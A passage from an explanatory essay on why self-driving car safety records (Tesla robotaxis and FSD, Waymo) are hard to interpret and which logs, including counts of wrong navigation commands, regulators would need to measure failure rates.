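Supervising drivers make the evidence harder to interpret, because when a driver takes over, nobody learns whether the car would have corrected itself. Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). A clean record for these cars would partly reflect the observers' skill.

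The share of incidents that reach the regulator is also uncertain. In its investigation of Tesla FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA concluded that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes (Jalopnik, *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*). The agency is separately auditing crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). A wrong turn that ends without a crash is even easier to miss, unless someone films it or complains.

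The public often can't check what companies do report. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents in the visibility file were either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) found similar redactions in the federal crash records.

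Counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the cars drive. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Tesla doesn't publish the number of its robotaxis, which NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates at 1,000. Miles would still be the wrong measure here, because a car can drive thousands of them without receiving a wrong command.

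### Records that would fix this

NHTSA already asks Tesla for much of the necessary information. The table compares what an investigator would need with the December 2025 letter.

| Record | What it would show | Does the letter ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation signal, with the time of each change | Whether the command was wrong, late or correct | Not by name |
| Map version, and conflicts between map and cameras | Whether an outdated map caused the error | Yes |
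| Lane the car planned to enter | Whether the car was trying to obey | Yes, for crashes |
| Driver's steering, braking and acceleration | Whether the driver or the car made the manoeuvre | Yes, for crashes |
| Miles driven with FSD on | General exposure | Yes |
| Number of wrong commands, including those the car handled safely | The failure rate itself | No |

For driverless taxis, the log should also include every suggestion from a remote worker. In the Tampa case, such a log would show whether anyone told the car to turn.

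The last row of the table is the hardest to fill, because a car that handles a wrong command well produces no incident. Companies could find many of these cases by looking for places where the map was later corrected, no road matched the car's command, or the car requested help. They would also need to check a random sample of ordinary trips, since a car that confidently follows a wrong command may show none of these signs.

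A large fleet could collect enough cases quickly. If a car responds safely to 300 randomly selected wrong commands in a row, its true rate of unsafe responses is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it provides more than half a million trips a week. If one trip in 10,000 included a wrong command, the fleet would encounter 300 of them in about six weeks.
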